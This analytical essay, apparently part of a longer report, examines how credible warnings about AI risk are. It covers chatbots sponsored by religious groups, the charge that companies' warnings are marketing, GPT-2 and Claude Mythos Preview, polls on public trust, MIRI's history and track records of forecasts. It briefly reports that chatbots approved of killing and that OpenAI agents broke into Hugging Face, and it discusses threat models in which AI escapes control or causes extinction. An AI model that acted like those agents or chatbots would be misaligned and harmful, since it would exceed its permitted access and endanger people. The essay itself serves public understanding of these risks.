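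Chatbots sponsored by religious groups have caused trouble too. In 2024 Catholic Answers, a Californian advocacy group, launched "Father Justin", an animated priest that heard confessions and offered absolution. Users complained that it had approved of baptising babies with the sports drink Gatorade and of marriage between siblings. The group quickly stopped presenting the character as a priest, and it now answers questions as a lay theologian. The Redeemed Christian Church of God, founded in Nigeria, has a chatbot called Apostle Stephen. When Fenton asked it for churches in Coventry, it would not list any without his name, email address and phone number. It led him through a prayer of salvation and then asked for his details again.

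Other errors could be dangerous. CBC News reported that several chatbots imitating the Hindu god Krishna have told users that killing someone is acceptable if it is their duty. Fenton and Shannahan also found Hindu chatbots that justified violence. These chatbots draw on the Bhagavad Gita, a scripture in which Krishna urges a reluctant warrior to fight. A chatbot may apply that advice to a user's quarrel with a neighbour without the context that a human teacher would explain.

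About a quarter of American pastors use AI to help write sermons, up from 12% in 2024, according to the Barna Group, which studies religious trends. Pope Leo has told priests that AI cannot share faith and so cannot give a true homily. Elder Gong told members of the LDS Church that AI "cannot replace revelation". If Jackson and colleagues are right, a congregation that discovers its pastor's sermon came from a chatbot may trust the next sermon less.

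### Religious leaders as messengers on AI risk

A few religious figures have joined campaigns against superintelligence. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan priest who advises the Vatican on AI, signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call to prohibit its development until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The following month, William Jones complained in an Adventist outlet that believers leave the biggest risks to "the tech people" (*God, Humanity and AI*, 2025). Most religious lobbying on AI still concerns children, workers and weapons.

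Religious leaders could plausibly reach people who distrust technologists. The conservatives in Engagious's focus groups were unconvinced by executives' warnings, and a pastor they already trust has no AI company to promote. Berinsky's work on rumours suggests that a Republican-leaning pastor who contradicted Trump on AI would be more persuasive than a Democrat who did the same. But Berinsky's research was about health care, and Engagious did not test warnings from clergy.

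Outreach Magazine's *Evangelicals View AI with Cautious Optimism, New Study Reveals* reports that about seven in ten of 1,039 American evangelicals were concerned about the future because of AI, and that 38% viewed it negatively and 25% positively. Their concern could have come from sermons, the news or their jobs, and surveys of believers can't show which. A better test of church influence would give churchgoers the same warning about AI, attributed at random to a pastor, a bishop, an engineer or an executive, and ask them weeks later what they believed and which policies they supported.

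In Orangeburg, Hutchinson preached about AI because his congregation kept asking about it. He thinks the more people hear predictions of doom, the more of them conclude that "the preacher must have been right". If he is right, warnings from AI researchers are making some preachers more credible, including preachers who oppose the slowdown that many of those researchers want.

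## When companies warn about their own products

AI companies' warnings about AI are the hardest to interpret because, unlike preachers, the companies have AI to sell. Everyone understands that recalling a car for faulty brakes is bad news for its maker. But when an AI company announces that its new system is dangerous, the danger usually comes from the system being extremely good at something, and customers pay for that. The warning can be an honest admission, an advertisement for the system's power, or both.

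*New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes a July 2026 Anthropic commercial that talks about asking the "hard questions" and hints at AI killing everyone. A company that pays to broadcast that idea presumably expects to gain from it. The gain may come from looking more responsible than its competitors, but a company that really was more responsible would also want people to know.

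### Criti-hype and the marketing charge

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word *criti-hype* in a 2021 essay. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) quotes his definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Suppose a start-up claims that its camera can read people's emotions, and a critic warns of a world in which employers read everyone's emotions. Neither has asked whether the camera works, and the critic has spread the start-up's claim to people who would have ignored an advertisement.

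Vinsel's complaint was about critics. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* describes a later essay in which he criticises academics who denounce the harms of technology but would rather study the latest hyped invention than things that are already hurting people. Applying his term to companies stretches it a little, because a company that warns about its own product makes both the claim and the criticism. Unlike the critics he described, the company also knows whether the product works.

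Seymour grants that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researchers behind the warnings of September 2026, believe what they say, but he argues that the more dangerous AI sounds, the stronger a company's case for continuing to build it. If AI is going to be dangerous, a careful company can argue that it must build the technology before a careless one does. "The risk is the justification," he writes. According to Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), an Italian summary of his argument, he also thinks that unfounded threats divert opposition and regulation from present harms.

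Michael Serazio, a communication professor at Boston College, makes the commercial version of the charge. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, and that investors need a reason to believe they would get something extraordinary for their money. A technology powerful enough to end civilisation could presumably also do routine office work. He thinks a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising", and that warnings are part of the sales pitch whether or not anyone intends them to be.

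The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* similarly connects the September warnings with Anthropic's planned share sale, which it says is projected to value the company at $2 trillion. It adds that AI executives often raise huge sums shortly after an ominous warning. That pattern is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies that train large models are raising money almost all the time, so nearly anything their executives say will come shortly before a funding round.

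In his own study of more than seventy television commercials for AI, Serazio found themes such as efficiency and helping people run a business. If fear sold AI to ordinary customers, more companies would probably use it in their paid advertisements. Anthropic's commercial seems unusual. Warnings may still impress investors, or businesses that buy security software, while putting off people who want help with a book club.

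A Fast Company article argues that AI brands are damaging themselves by constantly reminding customers how their products might ruin lives. It imagines Steve Jobs launching the iPhone with a talk about shrinking attention spans. Neither the article nor the critics who think that fear sells give sales figures.

The bigger problem with dismissing these warnings as marketing is that critics can explain almost any behaviour as self-serving. They can say a company is advertising if it warns the public and hiding something if it keeps quiet. A company with a truly dangerous product would have to say much the same things as one that was exaggerating, so someone has to examine the product to tell them apart.

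Seymour does try to show that the danger is unreal, arguing that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. In his view, researchers see regular behaviour, describe it as a goal, and then treat the description as a force that could produce new goals, such as survival. This is a fair warning about careless language, but MIRI's argument, illustrated by the chess program, depends only on persistent behaviour, not on desires.

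Seymour also treats as hype OpenAI's announcement that AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Internazionale, he objects that OpenAI built on the work of two mathematicians and that the Clay Mathematics Institute still considers the problem unsolved. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that the solution came with a computer-checked proof and that OpenAI denies having seen the mathematicians' work. Seymour's objections concern credit and official recognition more than whether the proof is correct, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI exaggerated what its agents can do.

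AI companies took up a fear that already existed, and some of their founders started them because of it. I. J. Good's paper appeared half a century before OpenAI existed. Other critics still say that the industry invented the fear, and the subheading of Ball's article *We're all going to die, but not from AI* calls it a story "imposed by the AI industry itself".

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any piece of text in fairly fluent English. It came in four sizes, ranging from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. OpenAI published only the smallest at first, then released the next size in May, the third in August and the largest in November.

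OpenAI's researchers explained the delay in releasing GPT-2 in a paper that VentureBeat quotes. They worried more about misuse of larger models because those write more coherently, and releasing the sizes one at a time would let them study each before publishing the next. This explanation was more modest than the one people remember. In The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson recalls that OpenAI held GPT-2 back because it was "too dangerous", then released it, and "nothing happened" except that people became more curious about OpenAI.

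OpenAI published what it learned along the way, so it is possible to check most of the warning:

- **Could the text fool people?** Largely, yes. In the August update, OpenAI reported research from Cornell University in which 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. A person had picked out the better samples, as a propagandist would.
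- **Could extremists adapt it?** Yes. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California trained versions that produced propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists.
- **Could software spot the fakes?** Only partly. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.
- **Did anyone misuse it?** By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using it for spam and phishing, but the company had found no actual cases.

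The warning therefore described the program's abilities correctly, but as far as anyone could tell, the misuse it predicted did not soon follow. Olson's "nothing happened" goes slightly further than the evidence, because people who used GPT-2 to write propaganda would not have said so, and OpenAI admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. Still, widespread misuse would probably have left some trace.

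The delay may not have protected anyone for long either. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had built equivalents of GPT-2. Some could have published theirs at any time, although none had released a full-size model.

The episode was odd as marketing because OpenAI had no product on sale. It did gain attention, which other researchers objected to. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His own institute had released a similar model, Grover, in stages. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the release was practice. Researchers would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes work, he argued, and if none existed, someone had to create them.

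It is sensible to practice withholding models while the stakes are low, but much of the audience took OpenAI's withholding of GPT-2 for a real emergency and remembered it as a false alarm. InfoQ (2026) reports that when Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI executives, withheld a model in 2026, people on Reddit asked whether this was GPT-2 again.

### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting *vulnerabilities*, the mistakes in software that let an attacker break in. The model had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic would not release it to the public, but would let companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase use it to repair their own software first, in a programme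 called Project Glasswing.

Opinions divided at once. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the independent developer Simon Willison accepted that the software industry needed time to prepare. A sceptic quoted by InfoQ suspected that the model might be extremely expensive and not much use for anything else, in which case Anthropic would be giving up little by withholding it. Olson found the company's evidence "unsettling" but said that, without access to the model, it was difficult to judge whether the warnings were exaggerated.

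Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that Anthropic was using "fear-based marketing". According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he compared the company to someone who builds a bomb, announces that it is about to fall on people's heads, and offers them a shelter for $100 million.

Anthropic was selling participants access, by its own account at $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) that the model took as input and $125 for every million it produced. But Altman was also selling a product, and he stood to gain if customers thought a rival was exaggerating. Nearly two weeks before his remark was reported, Fortune (2026) cited an Axios report that OpenAI was preparing its own advanced security system for phased release to a small group of partners. Fast Company noted that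 OpenAI soon launched a security tool and restricted access to it. This could mean that OpenAI had adopted fear-based marketing within weeks, or that both companies had a reason to be careful.

Later evidence supports Anthropic's warning much better than it supported OpenAI's in 2019. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, that it and about 50 partners had used the model to find more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The delay now came from checking the flaws, telling the people responsible and repairing them, rather than from finding them. By June the company was extending access to about 150 more organisations.

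These are Anthropic's own figures, but other people can check the flaws they describe, because the engineers who maintain a web browser can see whether a reported flaw exists and have to fix it if it does. July's break-in at Hugging Face also supports the claim Anthropic made in April, that AI systems could break into well-defended computers. Seymour objects that OpenAI's agents had not rebelled against anybody, since OpenAI had given them tools to act in the digital world and had loosened their restrictions to test them. He may be right, but Anthropic's claim did not depend on AI systems rebelling.

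Nobody knows how much damage the restriction prevented. The ten thousand flaws known to defenders show what the model can do, but not how many attackers would have used it or how quickly. A successful precaution looks much like an unnecessary one, since in both cases nothing terrible happens. In September Anthropic put its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, on general sale. That model refuses risky security requests or passes them to another model. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, explains that vetted organisations get the same model with looser safeguards under the name Mythos 5.1.

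Altman also suggested that some people use safety as a reason to keep AI in few hands, a complaint that still applies even if the danger was real. Project Glasswing did give some of the world's largest companies the first chance to protect themselves, while a small business running the same kind of software had to wait for someone else to fix it.

### What a warning reveals about the speaker

A warning is stronger evidence of sincerity when an insincere speaker would be less likely to give it. The following calculation illustrates this with invented numbers.

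Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a speaker sincerely believes the danger is grave. Sincere speakers warn 90% of the time. Insincere speakers warn 60% of the time if warnings help sales, but only 10% of the time if warnings are costly. Imagine 1,000 such speakers, of whom 200 are sincere:

| | Warning helps sales | Warning is costly |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere speakers who warn | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
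| Insincere speakers who warn | 480 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
| Sincere share of all who warn | 180 of 660, or 27% | 180 of 260, or 69% |

When warnings help sales, a warning raises the listener's estimate that the speaker is sincere from 20% to only about 27%, because many insincere speakers also warn. When warning hurts the speaker, the estimate rises to about 69%, because few insincere speakers do it. Listeners often don't know which situation they are in. A listener who thinks the two are equally likely would expect an insincere speaker to warn 35% of the time, so a warning would raise their estimate to about 39%.

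This is why it matters whether fear sells. Seymour and Serazio place AI companies in the left-hand column, while Fast Company's account of brands frightening away their customers belongs in the right-hand one. The same company can belong in both, because a warning about software flaws may attract banks that want protection, while a prediction of mass unemployment may annoy people who might have used the product at work.

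A company's actions can be better evidence of its sincerity than its statements if it loses money by them. Refusing to sell a model to the public gives up income that an insincere company would rather keep. How much Anthropic gave up is uncertain, since it still charged its partners and might have struggled to serve everyone. Candour that loses a company nothing calls for more caution, because it can also be a sales technique. Olson points to studies going back to the 1940s in which speakers became more persuasive by admitting weaknesses in their own case, especially with educated or sceptical audiences.

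The 69% is the chance that the speaker believes the danger is real, not the chance that it is. OpenAI's researchers may have been sincere about GPT-2, but the misuse they feared did not show up. The flaws in everyone's browsers would have been just as serious even if Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview for purely commercial reasons.

Employees who resign are a good test of the difference. Coxon told readers that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and leaving a job is a sacrifice, so his case is closer to the right-hand column. Even Seymour and The New Republic were willing to treat him as sincere. Being sincere means only that he believes his warning, so listeners can stop arguing about his motives and ask what he saw.

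People who resign may also be unrepresentative of the staff. Suppose that 1% of the staff at a company of 3,000 are convinced that catastrophe is likely. Those thirty people could resign with sincere warnings, one every few weeks, and readers might conclude that the whole company was terrified, because the 2,970 who stayed would not make the news. Some of those who stayed might share the fear but keep quiet because they need the salary, so the number of resignations can overstate or understate how common the fear is. Anonymous staff surveys would be a better guide.

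### Whom people trust on AI

When AI companies warn about their own products, they are addressing a public that has very little trust in their leaders. In late September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (29% answered "not so much" and 45% "none at all"), while only 3% had a lot.

Pollsters have not compared companies, scientists, governments and non-profits in one question about AI, so any comparison has to combine surveys. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) covers companies and Congress. It comes from a consultancy that advises organisations on public opinion and therefore has an interest in finding that they need help. CBS News (2026) asked about government policy. The closest figures for scientists are British and concern scientists in general. They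 come from a survey by King's College London and the charity Sense about Science, reported in Research Agenda's *Data* (2026).

| Who | Survey | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | Quinnipiac University Poll, US adults, September 2026 | 24% have some or a lot of trust |
| Eight technology and AI companies | Veleonis, 1,566 US voters, May 2026 | 59% named none as most trusted on responsible AI, or were unsure; Google led with 10% |
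| US Congress, as a regulator of AI | Veleonis, the same voters | 83% distrust it |
| US government policy on AI | CBS News, 2,064 US adults, May 2026 | About two-thirds doubt it will ensure appropriate use |
| Scientists in general | Research Agenda, 4,262 UK adults | 63% give them at least 7 out of 10 for trust |
| Scientists working in government | Research Agenda, the same adults | 42% have high trust |
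| Scientists working in private companies | Research Agenda, the same adults | 34% have high trust |

The British figures suggest that a scientist's employer can greatly reduce people's trust in her. They cover every kind of company, including makers of medicines and food, so the effect is not specific to AI. The researchers also found that trust depended less on how expert people thought scientists were than on whether they felt scientists were on the side of people like them. An audience may therefore accept that a computer scientist at an AI company knows the subject and still not believe her.

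Americans distrust their government on AI but still want it to regulate the technology more. In the Veleonis survey, 58% favoured more federal regulation, though a much larger share did not trust Congress to regulate responsibly. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

Pollsters have asked much less about non-profits. The closest evidence is a CNBC and Generation Lab survey of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34, which unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (2026) reports in Chinese. When asked who should regulate AI, 40% chose the federal government and 36% chose an independent body of experts. Many young people therefore want independent regulation, but that doesn't mean they trust the independent groups that already exist, or have heard of them.

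### Do the warnings cause the distrust?

The data so far don't link distrust of AI companies to the companies' warnings. No published poll from 2026 seems to have asked whether people consider those warnings sincere or a sales tactic, so the evidence is indirect, and most of it points to other causes.

When CBS News asked why companies encourage people to use AI, large majorities said the companies wanted to gain power for themselves and replace human workers. Smaller majorities said they wanted to advance science and medicine or make everyday tasks easier. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, and 76% thought businesses were not open enough about how they use AI. Both organizations did this polling before the September warnings.

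Worries about jobs are difficult to separate completely from companies' warnings, because the warnings may cause some of the worry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in January 2026 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Someone who distrusts Anthropic because they think it threatens their work may have got that idea from him.

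Experience with other technologies shows that companies can lose public trust without warning about their own products. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* reports that the share of Americans who believed genetically modified food was safe fell from 37% in 2014 to 27% in 2020, although most scientists considered it safe. The manufacturers had not warned during those years that their crops could be catastrophic. The article attributes falling confidence in vaccines mainly to suspicion of institutions, including the belief that drug companies put profit first and that regulators serve the industry. It describes the same kind of suspicion in attitudes to AI, along with fears about jobs, surveillance and a few powerful people taking most of the benefits.

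General dislike of technology firms explains only part of the pattern. In the Veleonis survey, Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft all had positive net ratings, averaging +20 points, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and X/xAI had net ratings between −20 and −42. People seem to like companies whose products they have used for years to shop, search or write documents. Meta was unpopular long before it was an AI company, so the low ratings of Anthropic and OpenAI may have nothing to do with what they say about extinction.

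In the two surveys that rate individuals, executives who warn about AI are not consistently less trusted than those who don't, which suggests that warnings aren't a major cause of distrust. In the CNBC survey, about 75% of young Americans distrusted Amodei and about 70% distrusted Altman and Musk, all of whom have warned of extinction. But about 70% also distrusted Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who later dismissed a 10% estimate of the risk as unscientific, and 79% distrusted Peter Thiel, who thinks the Antichrist might come to power by promising safety. Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company, Alphabet, did no better than Amodei.

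Veleonis measured net ratings, which are favourable answers minus unfavourable ones. Amodei scored −33, Altman −51 and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta −66. Amodei did better than Altman in this survey but slightly worse in the other, perhaps because he is less famous. People with no opinion of him do not lower his net rating, but many of them may say no when asked whether they trust him to act responsibly. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best in both surveys, but his net rating was still −3, and 65% of young Americans distrusted him. These comparisons are rough, since many respondents probably did not know what each of these men has warned about.

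## How research and campaign groups gain and lose credibility

MIRI and PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the most powerful systems, don't sell AI models, so critics can't easily accuse them of advertising one. Critics instead call such groups a cult, list their failed predictions, or point to people with similar fears who now face charges for serious violence. Each of these criticisms has some basis, but they are very different reasons for distrust.

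### The Singularity Institute and its first critic

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and took its present name in 2013. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky originally wanted it to build a superhuman AI itself. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, called AI's risks enormous and thought it "a shame that many laugh off such discussion", but he would not recommend the institute to donors (GiveWell, 2010).

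Jaan Tallinn, a co-developer of Skype who supported the institute, tried to change Karnofsky's mind. In an exchange published by GiveWell (2011), Tallinn quoted a Google developer who had urged colleagues to listen to Yudkowsky even if it was annoying to admit he was right. Karnofsky remained unconvinced and in May 2012 published a long critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012).

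The institute wanted to develop a theory of "Friendliness" for making the first superhuman AI's goals compatible with human ones. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched on such a machine relying on an untested theory of its safety. He also thought the institute had skipped important steps in its arguments.

Karnofsky's complaints about the organisation were more personal. It had few impressive endorsements and no clear targets, and in 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22% of that year's budget. Its staff and supporters also seemed to think they reasoned better than other people, without the achievements to prove it. He expected this belief to make them dismiss outsiders' objections and hire people who already agreed with them. Those habits are the most serious evidence for the cult charge, because a group that dismisses outside criticism can repeat a mistake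 for years.

The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, however, read a draft of Karnofsky's post and accepted that the criticisms were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered in writing. In the comments under the post, he said that when he had phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Yudkowsky admitted that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation. The post appeared on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky had founded, and several readers there praised Karnofsky warmly. One asked whether people who had ignored standard advice on running a charity might also be ignoring the basics when they disagreed with mainstream AI researchers.

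Cults don't usually treat critics like this. The replies probably helped the institute's reputation for honesty and hurt its reputation for competence, which are two different parts of credibility.

Karnofsky had said that clear endorsements from impressive people would shift his view somewhat. In 2012, supporters offered him two names, Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, neither of whom seemed to agree with the institute. By 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had signed the statement on extinction, but they were endorsing the seriousness of the danger, not the theory of Friendliness. Karnofsky later ran Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave MIRI large grants. But Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the MIRI supporters he had met relied mainly on the argument that the goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success justified a donation, an argument the institute's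 own leaders had rejected.

### Roko's basilisk

In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who did not help to create it. The post was deleted, and the story that followed did more than any other to make the community around the institute look like a cult. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong post, explains that Roko was arguing that nobody should build the kind of AI Yudkowsky had in mind. When another user objected that such threats would send a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. Many later accounts nevertheless treat his post as a threat meant to raise money.

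Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. He later explained that he had not believed the argument, but had been shocked that Roko immediately posted an idea that Roko himself thought would harm anyone who read it. He regretted not making this clear at the time.

The community's own wiki entry, *Roko's basilisk*, acknowledges that the ban backfired. LessWrong users could not discuss the argument on their own site, so they had little chance to say that most of them had rejected it. Outsiders pieced the story together from rumours and partial copies. RationalWiki, a site critical of the community, has its own *Roko's basilisk* article, which dates the name to early 2011 and its popularity on Google to late 2012. In *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama* (2022), a LessWrong user complains that anyone who looked up the forum found RationalWiki's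 account, and that journalists then repeated it. Slate published a version in 2014.

Some of the distress was apparently real. A critical essay, *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, cites a Slate report that Yudkowsky said the basilisk had given several users nightmares. A few anxious people can lose sleep over an argument that almost everyone around them rejects. The essay concedes that some "doomers" don't believe any version of the basilisk, but argues that the story still shows how much power rationalists expect a superintelligence to have.

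That is a fair use of the episode. It is also fair to say that Yudkowsky handled it badly, which is embarrassing for someone who teaches clear thinking. The accusation that the institute used the basilisk to scare people into donating is much more serious, and according to the LessWrong post, the sites that repeat it never cite an example.

### "Doomer" and "cult"

The insults became more political once AI was a large business. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that concern about AI risk had "developed into a cult". In August 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then advising President Trump on AI, said that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Both had money in the technology industry, so neither was neutral. The psychologist Steven Pinker had less to gain. In remarks quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*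 (2023), he described the discussion as "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, psychology and the history of technology, and complained of long chains of reasoning that added a dubious assumption at each step.

Pinker criticizes how people argue, and they can answer him by defending the steps in their argument. A label like "doomer" is harder to answer. It covers both MIRI's leaders, who put the chance of extinction above 90%, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who said more than 10%. Hubinger and MIRI's leaders disagree about whether companies should be building advanced AI at all, and Hubinger works for a company that is building it.

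Some campaigners have adopted the language of doom themselves, such as Liron Shapira, a PauseAI member who hosts a programme called *Doomed Debates*. In an essay linked from Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Wright accuses the pro-AI lobby of smearing Senator Bernie Sanders and the researchers Max Tegmark and David Krueger as stooges of China.

The cult charge is useful when it questions whether people reached their views independently. If ten people learned the same argument on one forum and then hired one another, their agreement is only slightly better evidence than one person's opinion. The charge was more plausible in 2012 than it is now, because Hinton, who has since raised similar concerns, spent his career building neural networks and did not come out of LessWrong.

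The label has not kept the groups at the margins either. *AI #185*, a sympathetic newsletter from September 2026, describes a "preference cascade", in which people who had kept a view quiet admit to it because others have started to. It reports that the cascade began before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and that Sanders and Representative Casar introduced an outright ban on superintelligence that week. In November, *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, by the journalist Jesse Singal, called Yudkowsky the godfather of the "doomer" camp but still treated extinction as a possibility that readers had to consider.

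### Forecasts that have come due

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (March 2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argues that doomers' forecasts of human-level AI within two or three years were badly wrong. He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who calls their predictions "nearly without exception, wrong". Marcus also argues that the forecasts sped up the race they were meant to slow, by giving AI companies free publicity and convincing Washington that language models were vital to national survival.

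Marcus gives the example of Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon and turned to OpenAI after Dario Amodei refused to let Anthropic's AI be used for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without human control. Marcus suggests that hype from doomers may have contributed to Hegseth's aggression, but this is a guess about one man's motives. The effect he describes also doesn't require the forecasts to be wrong, since an accurate warning about a powerful technology would make a defence department want it at least as much.

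Pinker made a related point that September in an open letter to the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. According to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, he found it ironic that many of the people driving the race to release AI products came from the group that had warned about them. The founders who started AI companies out of fear are better evidence for Pinker's point than Hegseth is.

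Marcus's complaint about accuracy is easier to check, partly because he reprinted a passage he wrote in the summer of 2025. In it, he said he had seen no evidence that language models could outcompete human scientists and technologists except in menial work "like autocomplete for coding", and he struggled to name any field in which they truly acted by themselves. A little over a year later, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face without the company noticing and had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Those judgements now look wrong, but his actual forecast was that developers would not fix every weakness on his list within 24 to 36 months. That period does not end until mid-2027 at the earliest, and he will be right if even one weakness remains.

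Alexander, who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 20%, replied to Pinker in October 2026 by reviewing Pinker's record. In 2022 they had disagreed about whether larger models would overcome simple failures, such as GPT-3's inability to say how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to two. Alexander expected that they would, and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 answered the trophy question correctly. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI still could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. Alexander concludes that people should expect each generation of models to beat the last, because nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of human ability.

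Pinker had already admitted in the September letter that he underestimated language models. Alexander has the stronger case on that point, though he chose the examples. But Pinker also argues that stories of doom confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, and better models do not refute that. MIRI responds that a capable machine with the wrong goal needs no such desire to cause a catastrophe.

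People worried about AI have also made wrong forecasts. In a 2022 essay on Yudkowsky's record, the researcher Ben Garfinkel recalled that the Singularity Institute had once expected its own AI to surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Yudkowsky did better with a later forecast. In 2021 he gave AI at least a 16% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Paul Christiano, another researcher worried about AI, gave it 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

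Karnofsky also predicted in his critique that advanced AI would most likely be a "tool" like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user, rather than an "agent" that acts on its own. A systems administrator replied in the comments with an argument that describes the following fourteen years fairly well. He said that people who automate work naturally go from a program that answers questions to one that acts on the answers, because checking every step is tedious.

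| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, around 2001 | Its own AI surpasses people by 2020 | Wrong |
| Karnofsky, 2012 | Advanced AI will mostly be tools, not agents | Wrong so far |
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | At least 16% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | It happened |
| Christiano, 2021 | 8% chance of the same | It happened |
| Pinker, 2022, according to Alexander | Larger models will not overcome simple failures | Wrong |
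| Marcus, 2025 | Not all listed weaknesses fixed within 24–36 months | Not yet due |
| Coxon, 2026 | AI could be out of control by the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Hubinger, 2026 | More than 10% chance of extinction within a decade | Not yet due |

These examples are too few and too hand-picked to rank the two camps. They do show that "nearly without exception, wrong" is an exaggeration, and that people who doubted what language models could do have often been wrong in the past few years.

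### Why quiet years prove little

Another critic, the AI company Mechanize, regards the case for extinction as impossible to disprove, in an essay that a LessWrong user reposted with comments as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. This is hard to reconcile with Mock's complaint, since a prediction cannot have failed already if nothing could count against it. Mock's complaint is more convincing about forecasts of what AI would be able to do by a certain date, and Mechanize's about the forecast of extinction itself.

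A few years without a catastrophe can be weak evidence about the risk of one. Suppose the risk is 10% per decade, spread evenly. The chance of getting through the decade is then 0.90. The chance of getting through one year is the tenth root of that, about 0.9895, and the chance of getting through three is 0.9895³, or about 97%. Someone who thinks there is no risk puts the chance of three quiet years at 100%, so three quiet years fit both views almost equally well.

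| Steady risk per decade | Chance of three years without catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 97% |
| 50% | 81% |
| 90% | 50% |

A listener who first thought "10% per decade" and "no risk" equally likely should have lowered the probability of "10% per decade" only from 50% to 49% after three quiet years. Halving the odds in its favour would take about 66 quiet years. Quiet years are stronger evidence against extreme claims, as the bottom row shows, but only if the claim is that the danger has already begun. Hubinger said that present models pose a low risk and that he was worried about later ones. On that view the risk is not steady, and quiet years before superintelligence are even weaker evidence against it.

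Yudkowsky gave the Olympiad result at least twice the probability that Christiano did, so when it happened, a listener had reason to at least double the odds on Yudkowsky's view relative to Christiano's. That one result was as strong a reason to favor one forecaster over the other as 66 uneventful years would be to favor no risk over a 10% risk. But it was evidence only about how fast AI improves, and a person can be right about that and wrong about whether AI will kill anyone.

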